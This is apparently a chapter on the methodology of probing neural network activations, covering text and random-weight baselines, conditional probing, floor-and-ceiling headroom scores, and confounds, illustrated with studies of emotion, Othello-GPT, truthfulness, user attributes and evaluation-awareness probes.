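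Sometimes we can tell from how a network is built that information is missing, without using a probe. A static vector, for example, cannot show whether a particular "walk" is a noun or a verb. In a model that reads from left to right, the vector at each position depends only on the words up to that point, as *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) explains. When such a model reads "She took a long walk", its vector for "long" can reflect how likely a noun is to follow, but it cannot contain the fact that "walk" comes next, so no probe, however large, could predict that word better than the preceding words allow.

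## What the input already gives away: baselines, floors and ceilings

Whatever a probe finds in a representation came from the input, and the input's wording alone is often enough to predict the label. Suppose a probe tells toxic comments from harmless ones with an AUC of 0.95. A classifier that only counts words may do just as well, because toxic comments contain slurs. The activations then encode toxicity in the minimal sense, but the score doesn't show that the network did more than pass the words along.

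A network's activations contain information about the input words. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) trained linear probes to identify the input token from its activations at each layer. The probes were highly accurate in the earliest layers and less accurate around the middle of the network. A toxicity probe can therefore rely on the slurs themselves, at least in the early layers. Researchers compare the probe with a baseline to find out how much of its score this explains, but the common baselines test different claims.

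### Four baselines and the claim each one tests

The simplest baseline always predicts the most common label. Comparing a probe with this baseline, or with shuffled labels, tests only whether the representation and the property are statistically dependent.

A word-count classifier is a baseline that predicts the label from how often each word occurs in the text, without using the network's activations. Variants count character n-grams (sequences of a few characters) or use TF-IDF, which gives less weight to words found in nearly every text. If a probe trained on the same labelled examples does better, the activations have supplied something that the classifier could not learn from the wording with that much data.

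Another baseline is a probe on the embedding layer, the stored vectors the network starts from. These vectors reflect what the model learned in training about which words resemble each other, but not the context a word appears in. A higher score at a later layer is evidence that the layers in between added relevant information, or at least made existing information easier to extract.

Finally, the experimenter can probe a network with the same architecture but random weights. If the probe scores as well on this network as on the trained one, its score is no evidence that training produced the property, because the architecture and the probe's own learning are enough to explain the score.

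*From Encoding to Generation* (Bollepally, Yamauchi and West, 2026) used several of these baselines in a study of emotion. The researchers ran 400 short descriptions of situations for each of ten emotions, such as "Someone broke my window with a soccer ball" for anger, through a Llama model with 3 billion weights. They averaged the activations over all tokens in each description and trained a linear probe to classify the emotion from these averages.

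| Method | Held-out accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 10.0 |
| Probe trained on shuffled labels | 10.6 |
| Probe on the embedding layer | 54.5 |
| Word counts (TF-IDF) | 54.6 |
| Probe on layer 11 | 63.6 |

The probe scores 63.6 percent, which is 54 points better than guessing, and word counts alone account for 45 of those points. The remaining 9 are more than three times their standard error on a test set of 800 descriptions, so they are unlikely to be due to luck. The embedding layer scores almost the same as word counts, probably because averaging its stored vectors discards word order and leaves little more than a summary of which words occur. Since those vectors also contain the model's knowledge of similar words, the 9 points probably come from what later layers do with the text. The study did not probe an untrained network, so we can't tell how much of the gain is due to training.

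The probe's advantage over word counts also varies widely from pair to pair. For telling "furious" from "grateful", the probe scored 98.0 percent and word counts 87.5. For telling "afraid" from "terrified", the probe scored 60.3 and word counts 61.4, so there is no sign that the activations supplied anything beyond the words for that pair. *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026) reports a similar exception for probes that identify the kind of step a model is taking in its written reasoning. These probes beat text classifiers overall in all three models, but did slightly worse than the classifiers on steps that break a problem into parts, because models introduce those steps with stock phrases.

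How much the words give away depends heavily on the property:

- **Toxicity and jailbreaks** (prompts meant to get around a model's safety training). Lee and Kondor found that word counts alone reach an AUC of 0.90 to 0.98.
- **Sycophancy**, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) found that word counts reach 0.84 to 0.97. The probes were better by 0.01 to 0.03 on a Gemma model and by 0.03 to 0.08 on a Llama model.
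- **The level of thinking a question demands**, on a standard educational scale with six levels. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing* (2026) reports 73 percent for word counts, 62 percent for sentence vectors from a separate model and 90 percent for the probe.

The last of these studies shows why one baseline is not enough. Sentence vectors are more sophisticated than word counts but did worse, so an experimenter who had tried only sentence vectors would have reported an advantage of 28 points instead of 17. A baseline's score also depends on how much labelled data it is trained on. In Lee and Kondor's work, word counts detected toxicity with an AUC of 0.904 after training on about 5,000 labelled comments, but only 0.836 after training on 500. A probe trained on thousands of examples will therefore look better than it should if the text classifier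 it is compared with was trained on only hundreds.

Experimenters can also write test inputs whose wording points to the wrong answer. *Structured but Silent* (2026), which probes for the abilities a request calls for, used 220 such requests. Probes on a Llama model got 79 percent right on the aspect that the wording was meant to disguise, while three text-only classifiers got about 62 percent. This is stronger evidence than a similar gap on ordinary requests, because the wording would also have misled a probe that relied on the usual cues.

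### What networks with random weights can do

*Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* (Zhang and Bowman, 2018) compared LSTMs trained on different tasks, such as translation and predicting the next word. An LSTM is an older kind of network that reads a sentence one word at a time and carries a summary forward. The control was an LSTM whose weights, including its word vectors, were all random. The probe had one hidden layer of 1,000 units and assigned each word one of 45 part-of-speech tags.

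| Tagging accuracy (%) | Probe trained on all sentences | Probe trained on 1 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Each word's most frequent tag | 89.9 | 81.8 |
| Untrained network, first layer | 93.8 | 74.5 |
| Best trained network | 97.0 | 94.8 |

When the probe is trained on all the sentences, the untrained network is only 3 points behind the best trained one and clearly ahead of a list of each word's usual tag. Zhang and Bowman suggest that the untrained network's random weights mix traces of neighbouring words into each vector, and that a large probe with plenty of data can memorise which word combinations go with which tag. With 1 percent of the sentences, the probe sees too few combinations to do this, and the untrained network falls below the word list, while the trained network loses only about 2 points.

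They tested the explanation by training probes to identify a word's neighbours from its vector. The probes did this better with the untrained network's vectors than with those of any trained network. If trained networks did well at tagging only because a probe could recover the neighbours, the untrained network should have been the best at tagging too, but it was not. Training must therefore have made information about grammar easier to extract, which agrees with Voita and Titov's later finding of a shorter description length for trained networks.

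A trained network can score below the random-weight baseline, because training can discard information about a property as well as organise it. When the probe had all the data, networks that Zhang and Bowman trained to reproduce their input sentence did slightly worse at tagging than the untrained network.

Wieting and Kiela (2019), in *No Training Required*, studied networks that turn the word vectors of a sentence into a single vector for the whole sentence. They kept good pretrained word vectors and combined them with random weights. Over ten standard tasks, such as judging film reviews, the best random method was on average 1.7 points behind InferSent, a trained network, and 0.4 points ahead of SkipThought, which had taken about a month to train. (The comparison is somewhat unfair to SkipThought, which used older word vectors.)

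Comparing the probing scores of trained and random sentence encoders shows where training helped. For predicting whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural, which a few words usually reveal, the best random method scored 84.0 percent, while the trained encoders InferSent and SkipThought scored 84.8 and 86.2. For detecting whether someone had swapped two adjacent words, which depends on order, averages of word vectors stayed at 50 percent, the level of guessing. SkipThought reached 69.4 percent, the best random network 62.9 and InferSent only 57.3. For identifying which of 1,000 words occurs in a sentence, a random method scored 97.1 percent and SkipThought 79.9.

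The two studies randomised different things. Zhang and Bowman's control tests whether training of any kind matters, while Wieting and Kiela's control and the untrained version of ELMo that Hewitt and Liang used test whether training matters beyond the word vectors. If a paper reports only "a random baseline", readers can't tell which of these claims it tested.

### Conditional probing

The usual way to use a baseline is to train one probe on it and another on the representation, then subtract the first probe's score from the second's. This can give the wrong answer when the baseline and the representation are informative about different cases.

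Suppose that nouns and verbs are equally common in a text, and that 90 percent of words appear in their usual role. The baseline $B$ is a static vector that gives each word's usual role, so a probe on it is right 90 percent of the time. The representation $R$ has a single activation, which is 1 for a word that is usually a noun but is used as a verb, −1 for the reverse, and 0 for all other words. A probe on $R$ alone gets the 10 percent of unusual cases right and guesses the rest, half of them correctly, so it is right $10 + 45 = 55$ percent of the time. Subtracting the baseline's accuracy gives $55 - 90 = -35$ points, even though $R$ contains the information that the baseline lacks. A linear probe on both $B$ and $R$ can give the activation in $R$ twice the weight of the usual role and be right every time, which is 10 points better than the baseline alone.

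Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, proposed measuring this contribution directly:

$$\text{conditional gain} = \text{Perf}([B; R]) - \text{Perf}([B; \mathbf{0}])$$

Here $\text{Perf}$ is the probe's score, and $[B;R]$ is the baseline and representation vectors joined end to end. The second probe gets zeros in place of the representation, so both probes are the same size. If the score is the negative cross-entropy, the gain estimates conditional usable information, which is how much $R$ adds for the chosen kind of probe when $B$ is already available.

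They applied conditional probing to ELMo, using its word vectors before any context as the baseline. With separate probes for part of speech, the first layer beat the baseline by 0.20 bits and the second by 0.16. With conditional probing, the figures were 0.22 and 0.20. As Hewitt and Liang had suspected, the second layer seemed worse mainly because it had lost some of what the word alone reveals, while keeping nearly all of what the context adds. In RoBERTa, a larger model, separate probes made part-of-speech information appear to decay in the later layers. Conditional probing showed that the part not available from the word vectors persists much deeper into the network.

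Conditioning on the baseline changed some results, but for names and sentiment the pattern across RoBERTa's layers stayed the same. The size of a conditional gain also has to be judged against how much information was available beyond the baseline. A gain of 0.20 bits is 80% of the total if 0.25 bits were available, but only 10% if 2 bits were.

### Floor, ceiling and headroom

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, provides such a scale by adding an upper reference point. The experimenter first declares a set of simple inputs $O$, for example the letters in a name. $I$ is the whole input that the network received, and $T$ is the property. For a numerical property, the two reference points are

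$$\text{floor} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(T \mid O)]}{\mathrm{Var}(T)}, \qquad \text{ceiling} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(T \mid I)]}{\mathrm{Var}(T)}$$

Each numerator is the squared error that the best possible predictor would still make with those inputs, so the floor and ceiling are the highest R-squared reachable from $O$ and from $I$. The difference between them is the headroom. The share of it that a probe recovers is

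$$U = \frac{\text{score} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

A representation is a function of the input, so no probe on it can exceed the true ceiling. A probe can easily score below the floor, but Garg calls it a floor because a score at or below that level is no evidence that the representation contains anything about the property beyond what the simple inputs contain.

Garg's results for scGPT, a network trained on gene activity in single cells, show how much the floor and ceiling can change the interpretation of a probe's score. The probed property combined a gene's variation between cells with the measurement depth in each cell, and the declared simple input, which set the floor, was depth alone. On one dataset, the probe had an R-squared of 0.81, with a floor of 0.60 and a ceiling of 0.97, so it recovered 57 percent of the headroom between them. On another, its R-squared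 was 0.57, with a floor of 0.13 and the same ceiling, so it recovered 52 percent. The raw scores differ by 0.24, but the probe recovered almost the same share of the headroom on both datasets.

Like the subtraction of separate scores, $U$ penalises a representation for discarding something that $O$ contains. Garg therefore also defines a conditional version, in which the probe gets both $O$ and the representation. With perfect predictors, $U$ never exceeds the conditional version, so it may understate what the representation adds but doesn't overstate it.

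### Two ways to lose the headroom

If the floor and ceiling nearly coincide, a high score can't show much. Garg proves that this can happen for two reasons. Suppose the property $T = f(O, Z)$ depends on the simple inputs $O$ and on a hidden variable $Z$ that the network must infer. The rest of the input, $X$, provides evidence about $Z$.

In the first case, the property hardly depends on the hidden variable. Let $L(O)$ be the most that $T$ can change for each unit of change in $Z$. Then

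$$\text{headroom} \le \frac{\mathbb{E}[L(O)^2\,\mathrm{Var}(Z \mid O)]}{\mathrm{Var}(T)}$$

If $L(O)$ is small, even perfect knowledge of $Z$ would barely improve the prediction, and the floor lies close to the ceiling.

In the second case, the property may depend strongly on $Z$, but the input reveals little about it. Let $M$ be the most that $T$ can vary as $Z$ varies. Then

$$\text{headroom} \le \frac{M^2\, I(X; Z \mid O)}{2\,\mathrm{Var}(T)}$$

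where $I(X;Z \mid O)$ is the information, in natural units rather than bits, that the rest of the input gives about $Z$ beyond the simple inputs. If it is close to zero, nobody could infer $Z$ from the input, and the ceiling falls to the floor.

Garg tested both on small transformers trained to do meta-analysis, the statistical combination of many studies of one question. Each network received the results and sampling variances $\sigma_i^2$ of 32 simulated studies and had to estimate the overall effect. The right weight for a study is $1/(\sigma_i^2 + \tau^2)$, where $\tau^2$ is the variance of the true effect between studies. $\tau^2$ is not in the input, so the network has to infer it from how widely the results scatter. The probe's target was the logarithm of the total weight, and the simple inputs were the sampling variances. Because Garg wrote the simulation, the exact floor and ceiling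 could be computed by numerical integration.

Garg then changed the data so that sampling noise, rather than real differences between studies, made up most of the variation.

| Largest network | Original data | Noisier data |
|---|---|---|
| Probe's R-squared | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Floor | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Ceiling | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| Share of headroom | 0.78 | 0.82 |

The ceiling fell more than the raw score, and the share of headroom rose slightly, so the lower score is not evidence that the representation deteriorated. Noise reduced the headroom from both ends. It made the total weight depend less on $\tau^2$, which raised the floor by 0.08, and made the scattered results less informative about $\tau^2$, which lowered the ceiling by 0.36. Conditional probing without a ceiling would have been misleading here, since the gain fell from 0.58 to 0.31. The headroom, estimated with the same linear probes,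 fell from 0.62 to 0.33, so the conditional share stayed at 0.95.

The network's own estimates of the effect also had about 12 times the squared error. Garg attributes the fall in the probe's score to the data, and the exact reference points support that, but they don't show why the network's estimates got worse. The network's error went from 1.03 to 2.08 times that of an ideal estimator that knows $\tau^2$, and Garg did not compute the lowest error possible without knowing $\tau^2$. The network may have kept the information in its activations but used it less well.

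### Four published claims, re-examined

Garg also computed floors for four well-known studies of language models, using only the text or moves that each network had received. For each floor, Garg compared several kinds of linear and nonlinear predictors on part of the training data, then used the best one's score on the test data. Garg set the ceiling to 1 throughout.

#### Places on a map

Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) trained linear probes on Llama-2 to predict the coordinates of places from their names. Garg set a floor by predicting the coordinates from only short sequences of letters in each name.

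| Places | Floor (R-squared) | Probe, 7B / 70B model | Share of headroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | 0.61 | 0.88 / 0.91 | 0.70 / 0.77 |
| United States | 0.46 | 0.80 / 0.86 | 0.63 / 0.75 |
| New York City | 0.33 | 0.22 / 0.36 | −0.17 / 0.04 |

Spelling predicts location because names follow the local language, and some of the American entries included the state. The probes still recover most of what spelling leaves unexplained, so the claim holds up well for the world and the United States. In New York City, the names often contain boroughs and numbers. The larger model's score is within the floor's 95 percent interval of 0.29 to 0.37, and the smaller model's is below it, so these scores are not evidence that either model has a map of the city.

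#### The Othello board

In the board game Othello, two players place black and white discs, and each move flips the opposing discs it traps in a line. Othello-GPT is a small transformer trained only on lists of moves. Li and colleagues (2022) trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty, and took the probes' success as evidence that the network had formed a model of the board.

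Garg repeated the experiment on 1,000 random games using three floors, each of which includes the previous one's inputs. None simulates flips. The richest records which player placed a disc on each square, so it describes the board as it would look if no disc ever changed colour.

| Simple inputs | Floor for disc colour | Share: colour, linear probe | Share: colour, nonlinear probe | Share: "mine or theirs", linear probe |
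|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move number and square | 0.62 | 0.33 | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| Also the last four moves | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.68 | 0.96 |
| Also who placed each disc | 0.80 | −0.30 | 0.45 | 0.92 |

The linear probe for disc colour had an accuracy of 0.74, where guessing gives 0.46. The moves determine the board completely, so the ceiling really is 1. With the richest floor, the calculation is

$$U = \frac{0.74 - 0.80}{1 - 0.80} = -0.30$$

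A program that leaves out the central rule of the game does better than the probe. But −0.30 exaggerates the shortfall, because the floor came from a nonlinear predictor and the probe was linear. When both are linear, the floor is 0.76 and $U$ is −0.07. Conditional probing gives a gain of −0.001. By each of these measures, the linear probe for colour adds nothing to a record of who placed each disc.

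The result changes if the probe predicts whether a disc belongs to the player about to move, an encoding that Nanda and colleagues (2023) introduced. A linear probe then has an accuracy of 0.99 and recovers 92 percent of the headroom above a floor of 0.81. (Garg computed the 92 percent from unrounded scores; the rounded ones would give 95 percent.) The network has therefore put the effect of the flips into a form that a weighted sum can extract.

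The two results are compatible. "Mine" means black on black's turn and white on white's turn, so a probe for colour has to combine ownership with whose turn it is. No weighted sum can do this, as with the earlier noun-verb rule on two activations, but a nonlinear probe for colour reaches 0.89. Someone who ran only the linear probe would have wrongly concluded from its negative share that the network didn't keep track of the flips.

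#### True and false statements

Marks and Tegmark (2023) found directions in Llama-2's activations that separate true statements from false ones. In most of their datasets, a classifier given only the wording does about as well as guessing. The exceptions are statements that one number is larger or smaller than another, where it reaches 0.97 to 0.99. It can learn, for example, that statements calling a number in the nineties larger than another number are usually true. A probe that does well on these statements alone therefore shows little.

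When Garg trained the wording classifier on the number statements and tested it on statements about Spanish translations, it scored 0.49. Wording can't explain the published probes' score of 0.97 on the same test, which is 94 percent of the way from 0.49 to a perfect score.

A low floor needs checking, as another pair of datasets shows. A wording classifier trained only on "larger than" and tested on "smaller than" got every statement wrong, because each cue it had learned now indicated the opposite answer. Treating that score of 0.00 as evidence that the wording carries no information would be a mistake, so Garg doesn't compute $U$ in such cases. The published probe on the 13-billion-weight Llama-2 scored 0.07 in this test, almost the same as the wording classifier.

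#### Facts about the user

Chen and colleagues (2024) trained probes on Llama-2-Chat to predict a user's age, gender, education and economic status from a conversation. They reported accuracies of 0.94 to 0.98 for the probes meant to read these attributes. A classifier that sees only the wording of the conversation sets the floor for each attribute, at 0.92 to 0.98, and each published score is within the 95 percent interval of its floor. The floor is just as high when the classifier sees only the user's turns.

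This happens because language models wrote the conversations while playing users with a given attribute, and naturally put that attribute into words. A classifier trained on conversations by GPT-3.5 drops to between 0.76 and 0.90 when tested on ones by Llama-2-Chat, so part of the cue is the writing style of the model that played the user. The probes would score about the same on these conversations whether or not Llama-2-Chat forms a picture of its user, so their scores aren't evidence either way. To find out, a researcher would need conversations whose wording doesn't reveal the attribute.

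With so little headroom, $U$ is useless. For education, the probe scored 0.96 and the floor was 0.97, a one-point difference that becomes a share of −0.24. Comparing the raw scores is better in such cases.

### How far the reference points can be trusted

The floor depends on what the experimenter declares to be a simple input. In the Othello experiment, the same probe recovers a third of the headroom above one floor and falls below another. Both results are correct, because the lower floor tests whether the probe recovers more than the stage of the game, while the higher one tests whether it recovers information about flips. In other cases the choice hardly matters. When Garg probed a network for the energy levels of molecules, the share of headroom for one level was 0.71 with a floor based on chemical composition and 0.69 with a much richer one. Garg recommends declaring the inputs before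 looking at the probe's scores, and reporting several floors where no single choice is obvious.

In text, the letters of "Paris" identify the word, so by Pimentel and colleagues' argument, a perfect predictor would reach the ceiling from spelling alone, leaving no headroom. The floors for the language models therefore measure what an ordinary predictor can learn from the wording with the probe's own training data, not how much information the wording contains. The headroom is what the network adds through knowledge from its training or through computation. A better predictor or more labelled examples would raise the floor and lower every share.

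The ceiling of 1 is exact for Othello but a guess for the rest. Different places can share a name, so even an ideal reader presumably couldn't locate every place from its name alone, and nobody knows how close it could get. If the true ceiling for world places were 0.95, the smaller Llama-2 model would have recovered about 79 percent of the headroom instead of 70. Too high a ceiling makes a positive share look smaller, while too weak a predictor for the floor makes it look larger. These errors partly cancel, but by an unknown amount, so shares such as 0.70 and 0.77 are approximate.

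Baselines also have sampling error, which researchers often ignore. *Excess Separability* uses probes to test whether a model saw a benchmark's questions during training, and subtracts a baseline for differences in wording between the suspect questions and the comparison set. One test gave a p-value of 0.0075 on the assumption that the baseline was exact. But across different random splits, the baseline estimates had a standard deviation 1.3 to 1.6 times that of the scores from shuffled labels. Including this variation raised the p-value to 0.0745, and the study's only significant result was no longer significant.

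## When the probe finds a correlated property instead of the named one

A text baseline can catch a misleading cue only if the cue is in the wording and an ordinary classifier can learn it. More generally, a probe may detect a confound, a different property that correlates with the named one in the probe's data. Held-out examples from the same source have the same confounds, so held-out accuracy can't show which property the probe detects. If a yes-or-no property and its confound agree on every example, every probe has the same accuracy for both. If they agree on 90 percent of the examples, a probe that perfectly detects only the confound still scores 90 percent on the named property.

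Several studies have trained probes to tell whether a prompt comes from a test of the model or from an ordinary user. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) trained one on Llama 3.1 8B, labelling prompts from three standard benchmarks "evaluation" and opening messages from ShareGPT, a collection of real users' chatbot conversations, "deployment". The two sets had similar lengths, but the benchmark prompts followed rigid templates such as multiple choice, while the users wrote freely. The probe classified 98.8 percent of the benchmark prompts and none of the users' messages as "evaluation". Devbunova then had another language model rewrite users' messages as benchmark-style questions that asked for the same thing, and the probe classified 94.5 percent of these as "evaluation". Rewriting the messages in an academic tone without the template had almost no effect,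 which shows that the probe had mostly learned to recognise the format.

Whether relying on a correlated property is a fault depends on the classifier's purpose. *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data* (Snoek, Miletić and Scholte, 2018) discusses classifiers that predict a person's gender from a brain scan. Men have larger brains on average, and brain size alone predicted gender with a score of about 0.8, where guessing gives 0.5. Brain size is useful if the goal is only accurate prediction, but it is a confound in a study of local differences in anatomy. Even for prediction, a correlated property helps only where the correlation holds. Probes for malicious requests in *False Sense of Security* (2025) scored above 98 percent on held-out data from the same source, but their scores fell by between 15 and 99 points on other data.

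### Why a probe uses a confound it does not need

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a probe may use the confound even when the named property is easy to find. Their lemma is about a maximum-margin probe, which uses the flat boundary that is farthest from its nearest training example, among all those that classify the training examples correctly. A linear probe trained with cross-entropy and no penalty on its weights approaches the same boundary if the training examples can be separated perfectly and training goes on long enough.

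The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$. The lemma makes three assumptions about the data:

1. The representation is frozen, centred on zero, and divides neatly into $z_p$, the features that would change if one changed the named property in the input, and $z_m$, all the others.
2. The property's own features are enough. Some probe $w_p \cdot z_p$ classifies every training example correctly.
3. Take the best probe that uses only $z_p$, and the examples nearest to its boundary. For these few examples, the other features also predict the label, so there is a unit vector $\varepsilon$ with $y(\varepsilon \cdot z_m) > 0$.

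The maximum-margin probe then gives $z_m$ a weight other than zero, although this cannot improve its accuracy on the training data.

The proof tilts the clean boundary slightly and shows that the margin grows. Scale $w_p$ so that $y(w_p \cdot z_p)$ equals 1 for the nearest examples and exceeds 1 for the rest. The margin is then $1/\|w_p\|$. A probe tilted by the angle $\theta$ is

$$c_\theta(z) = \cos\theta\,(w_p \cdot z_p) + \|w_p\|\sin\theta\,(\varepsilon \cdot z_m)$$

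Its weight vector has the same length as before, so its margin is wider if $y\,c_\theta(z)$ exceeds 1 for every example. For the nearest examples,

$$y\,c_\theta(z) = \cos\theta + \|w_p\|\sin\theta \; y(\varepsilon \cdot z_m)$$

When $\theta$ is small, the cosine is only about $\theta^2/2$ below 1, while the second term grows in proportion to $\theta$, so the total exceeds 1. The other examples started above 1 by at least some fixed amount, so they stay above 1 if the tilt is small enough. The best clean probe therefore never has the widest margin.

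The effect can be large enough that the probe weights the confound as heavily as the property. Suppose half the examples have the features $(y, y)$ and the other half $(3y, -y)$, where the first feature is the property and the second is the confound. The confound agrees with the label in the first half and disagrees in the second, so it is uncorrelated with the label overall. A probe that uses only the property classifies everything correctly with a margin of 1. The examples $(y, y)$ set this margin, and in them the confound agrees with the label, as the third assumption requires. Tilting the probe by $\theta$ toward the confound puts the two groups at distances of $\cos\theta + \sin\theta$ and $3\cos\theta - \sin\theta$ from the boundary. At 10 degrees the margin is 1.16. It is widest at 45 degrees, where both distances are 1.41 and the two features have equal weight.

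This probe also gets 100 percent on held-out examples, so accuracy does not distinguish it from the clean one. But on an example $(y, -2y)$, the probe's sum is $y - 2y = -y$, so it gives the wrong label, whereas the clean probe would be right.

The lemma assumes that the representation encodes the property, so it does not cast doubt on that conclusion. But the probe's weights may not point along the property's own direction, which matters when they are used to find a direction to project out in order to remove the property. The lemma shows only that the weight on the confound is not zero, so it could be tiny, and real representations rarely divide as neatly as the first assumption requires.

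### Detecting something that is not there

The problem is worse when the network has no features for the named property at all. Kumar and colleagues built such cases. In one, a network had to decide whether a sentence contained number words such as "fifteen". Some sentences were made longer by adding ten copies of a filler word, but the network's training sentences either all had the filler or all lacked it, so representing length would not have helped it do the task. They then trained probes to predict length from the network's activations, using datasets in which length correlated to different degrees with the presence of number words.

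When the two properties were unrelated, the probe's accuracy was about 50 percent, which correctly indicated that the activations did not contain the property. Accuracy rose with the correlation. It also rose when a probe was trained to detect negation words such as "never" from the activations of a RoBERTa model fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence contradicts another. In another experiment, the activations did contain the property, and the probe scored about 94.5 percent without any correlation. Adding the correlation raised its accuracy further, which would make an experimenter overconfident.

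In a dataset where long sentences usually contain number words, activations that reveal number words also carry information about length, so they do encode length in the minimal sense. The probes' success doesn't show that the network formed features for length, or that its activations would still carry information about length in a dataset where long sentences were no more likely than short ones to contain number words.

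An experimenter who has labels for the suspected confound can look at the examples where it disagrees with the property. If they make up 20 percent of the data, a probe that detects only the confound scores 80 percent overall and gets every one of them wrong. Kumar and colleagues turn this into a score by comparing the probe with one trained on data where the confound never varies:

$$\psi = \left|\,1 - \frac{\text{accuracy of the probe on these examples}}{\text{accuracy of the clean probe on these examples}}\,\right|$$

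A probe with 40 percent accuracy gets $\psi = 0.5$ when the clean probe has 80 percent. In all three experiments, $\psi$ rose as the correlation grew stronger, so the probes relied more on the confound.

In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) tested how well a probe could do when trained only on confounds. They used ResNet-50, the image classifier that Alain and Bengio had probed, and 148 kinds of object. For horses, they trained an ordinary linear probe on 50 images with a horse and 50 without. They then ran it on more horse-free images until it had mistaken 50 of them for horse images. Using no images of horses, they trained a second probe to separate these 50 mistakes, labelled "horse", from ordinary horse-free images.

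Across the 148 objects, the second kind of probe recognised the real object with an average accuracy of 74 percent, compared with 81 percent for the ordinary probes and 50 percent for guessing. The weight vectors of the two probes had an average cosine similarity of 0.62 (1 means the same direction, 0 means perpendicular). Probes for "sink" and "toilet", which tend to occur in the same rooms, had a similarity of 0.44. Visualisations suggested that the ordinary probes had picked up roads and vegetation for cars, and grass or hay for horses. For buildings, they often responded to the upper corners of the image, perhaps because a patch of sky there shows that the picture was taken outdoors.

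The accuracy of 74 percent is the stronger of the two results. The similarity of 0.62 is partly a product of the method, because the first probe chose the second one's training images and the second would tend to copy the first whatever the first had learned. The 74 percent does not measure background alone, since a horse-free image that a horse probe misclassifies may well contain a cow, and a four-legged shape is part of what makes a horse recognisable. But a probe trained without any examples of the object can still score not far below the usual level, so a score of 81 percent is weak evidence that a probe has found the object itself.

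### Balanced data

The obvious remedy is to collect data in which the confound no longer predicts the label. Devbunova trained a second probe on all four combinations of purpose and format. The free-form evaluation prompts were opening lines from MuTual, a benchmark of reasoning about dialogues. The table shows the percentage of prompts that each probe classified as "evaluation".

| Training data | Benchmark prompts | Lines from MuTual | Users' messages | Users' messages in benchmark format |
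|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format tied to purpose | 98.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 94.5 |
| All four combinations | 98.5 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 7.2 |

Balancing the format clearly reduced the probe's reliance on format. Devbunova concludes that the second probe has learned the underlying distinction between evaluation and deployment, but the data do not support that. All the deployment prompts, rewritten or not, come from ShareGPT, and none of the evaluation prompts do, so the probe may have learned what ShareGPT users tend to ask about. The perfect score on MuTual even counts against Devbunova's reading, because the opening line of an everyday conversation, taken out of its test question, contains little to mark it as a test.

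Balancing the data can also introduce new confounds. The rewriting model had filled in an answer in some of the rewritten messages. The first probe classified 55 to 70 percent of the multiple-choice versions as "evaluation" before Devbunova removed these answers, and 94 to 95 percent afterwards. Leaving the answers in would have hidden much of the format effect.

If new data can't be collected, an experimenter can balance the existing data by discarding examples. Snoek and colleagues did this with 217 brain scans, keeping 117 for one kind of measurement and 131 for another, so that brain size and gender were nearly uncorrelated. Balancing removed a useful cue and nearly half the data, but the classifier often did better because the discarded people tended to be the ones who were hard to classify. In a simulation they picked because it showed the largest effect, accuracy rose from 59 to 80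 percent. The original classifier had misclassified 75 percent of the discarded examples and 20 percent of the others.

Balance over the whole dataset is not enough either. In the worked example, the confound is already independent of the label, yet the probe gives it half the weight because the confound always matches the label among the examples where the property's feature is weak. Adding the examples $(y, -y)$ and $(3y, y)$ fixes this, because the confound then takes both values at each strength of the property. The widest margin is now 1, and the probe gives the confound no weight. Kumar and colleagues prove that this works whenever the property has a single feature, because the probe then uses the other features only if they predict the label among the examples nearest to the clean boundary.

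### Minimal pairs and matching

Minimal pairs, which are two inputs that differ in the named property and as little else as possible, come close to this kind of balance. *CG-Probes* (2026) grades patients' questions to a hospital. Questions about liver metastases and questions about parking get very different grades, so a probe could assign grades by recognising the topic. The study therefore pairs each question with a higher-graded one on the same topic and uses a grouped split by topic.

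*When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) does something similar for moral content. Both halves of a pair contain the same morally loaded verb, such as "betray", and only the context makes one half worse than the other. A probe trained on some sentence constructions still scored 0.85 on constructions it had not seen. The design rules out the verb as a cue, but the paper goes too far in arguing that no probe relying on a single surface feature could pass this test. The surrounding words must differ between the halves, and a cue in those words could carry over if it recurs in several constructions. Kumar and colleagues, who recommend pairs of this kind for removing a property from a network, also warn that the result depends on how varied the pairs are and whether they cover every aspect of the confound.

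When one can't write pairs, one can match whole sets of examples on nuisance variables, which are measured properties that might otherwise reveal the label. *Excess Separability* tests whether a model saw a benchmark's questions in training, so it needs a comparison set that the model has not seen. For GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, that set is GSM1k, a newly commissioned counterpart with a similar human solve rate, similar numbers of solution steps and answers of similar size. Matching on these properties would miss others, such as a difference in style between the writers of the two sets.

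### Regressing the confound out

Matching costs data, so many researchers subtract the confound instead. For each activation $X_j$, they fit a regression on the confound $C$ and keep what the regression leaves unexplained:

$$X_j^{\text{corrected}} = X_j - C\hat{\beta}_j$$

They then train the probe on the corrected activations. When Snoek and colleagues fitted these regressions to the whole dataset before cross-validation, the classifier scored significantly below chance in many of their analyses, because the correction left less signal than random data would contain. Fitting the regressions on the training part of each fold, and applying them unchanged to the test part, removed this bias. They concluded that, of the methods they compared, only this one controls for confounds properly.

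That conclusion holds for linear classifiers. Hamdan, Love and colleagues (2023) found in *Confound-leakage* that the correction can put the confound into the data when the classifier is nonlinear. In an extreme test, they shuffled the features of a banking dataset so that they contained no information about the label, then used the label itself as the confound to remove. A small decision tree had an AUC of 0.48 on the shuffled features and 0.99 after the correction.

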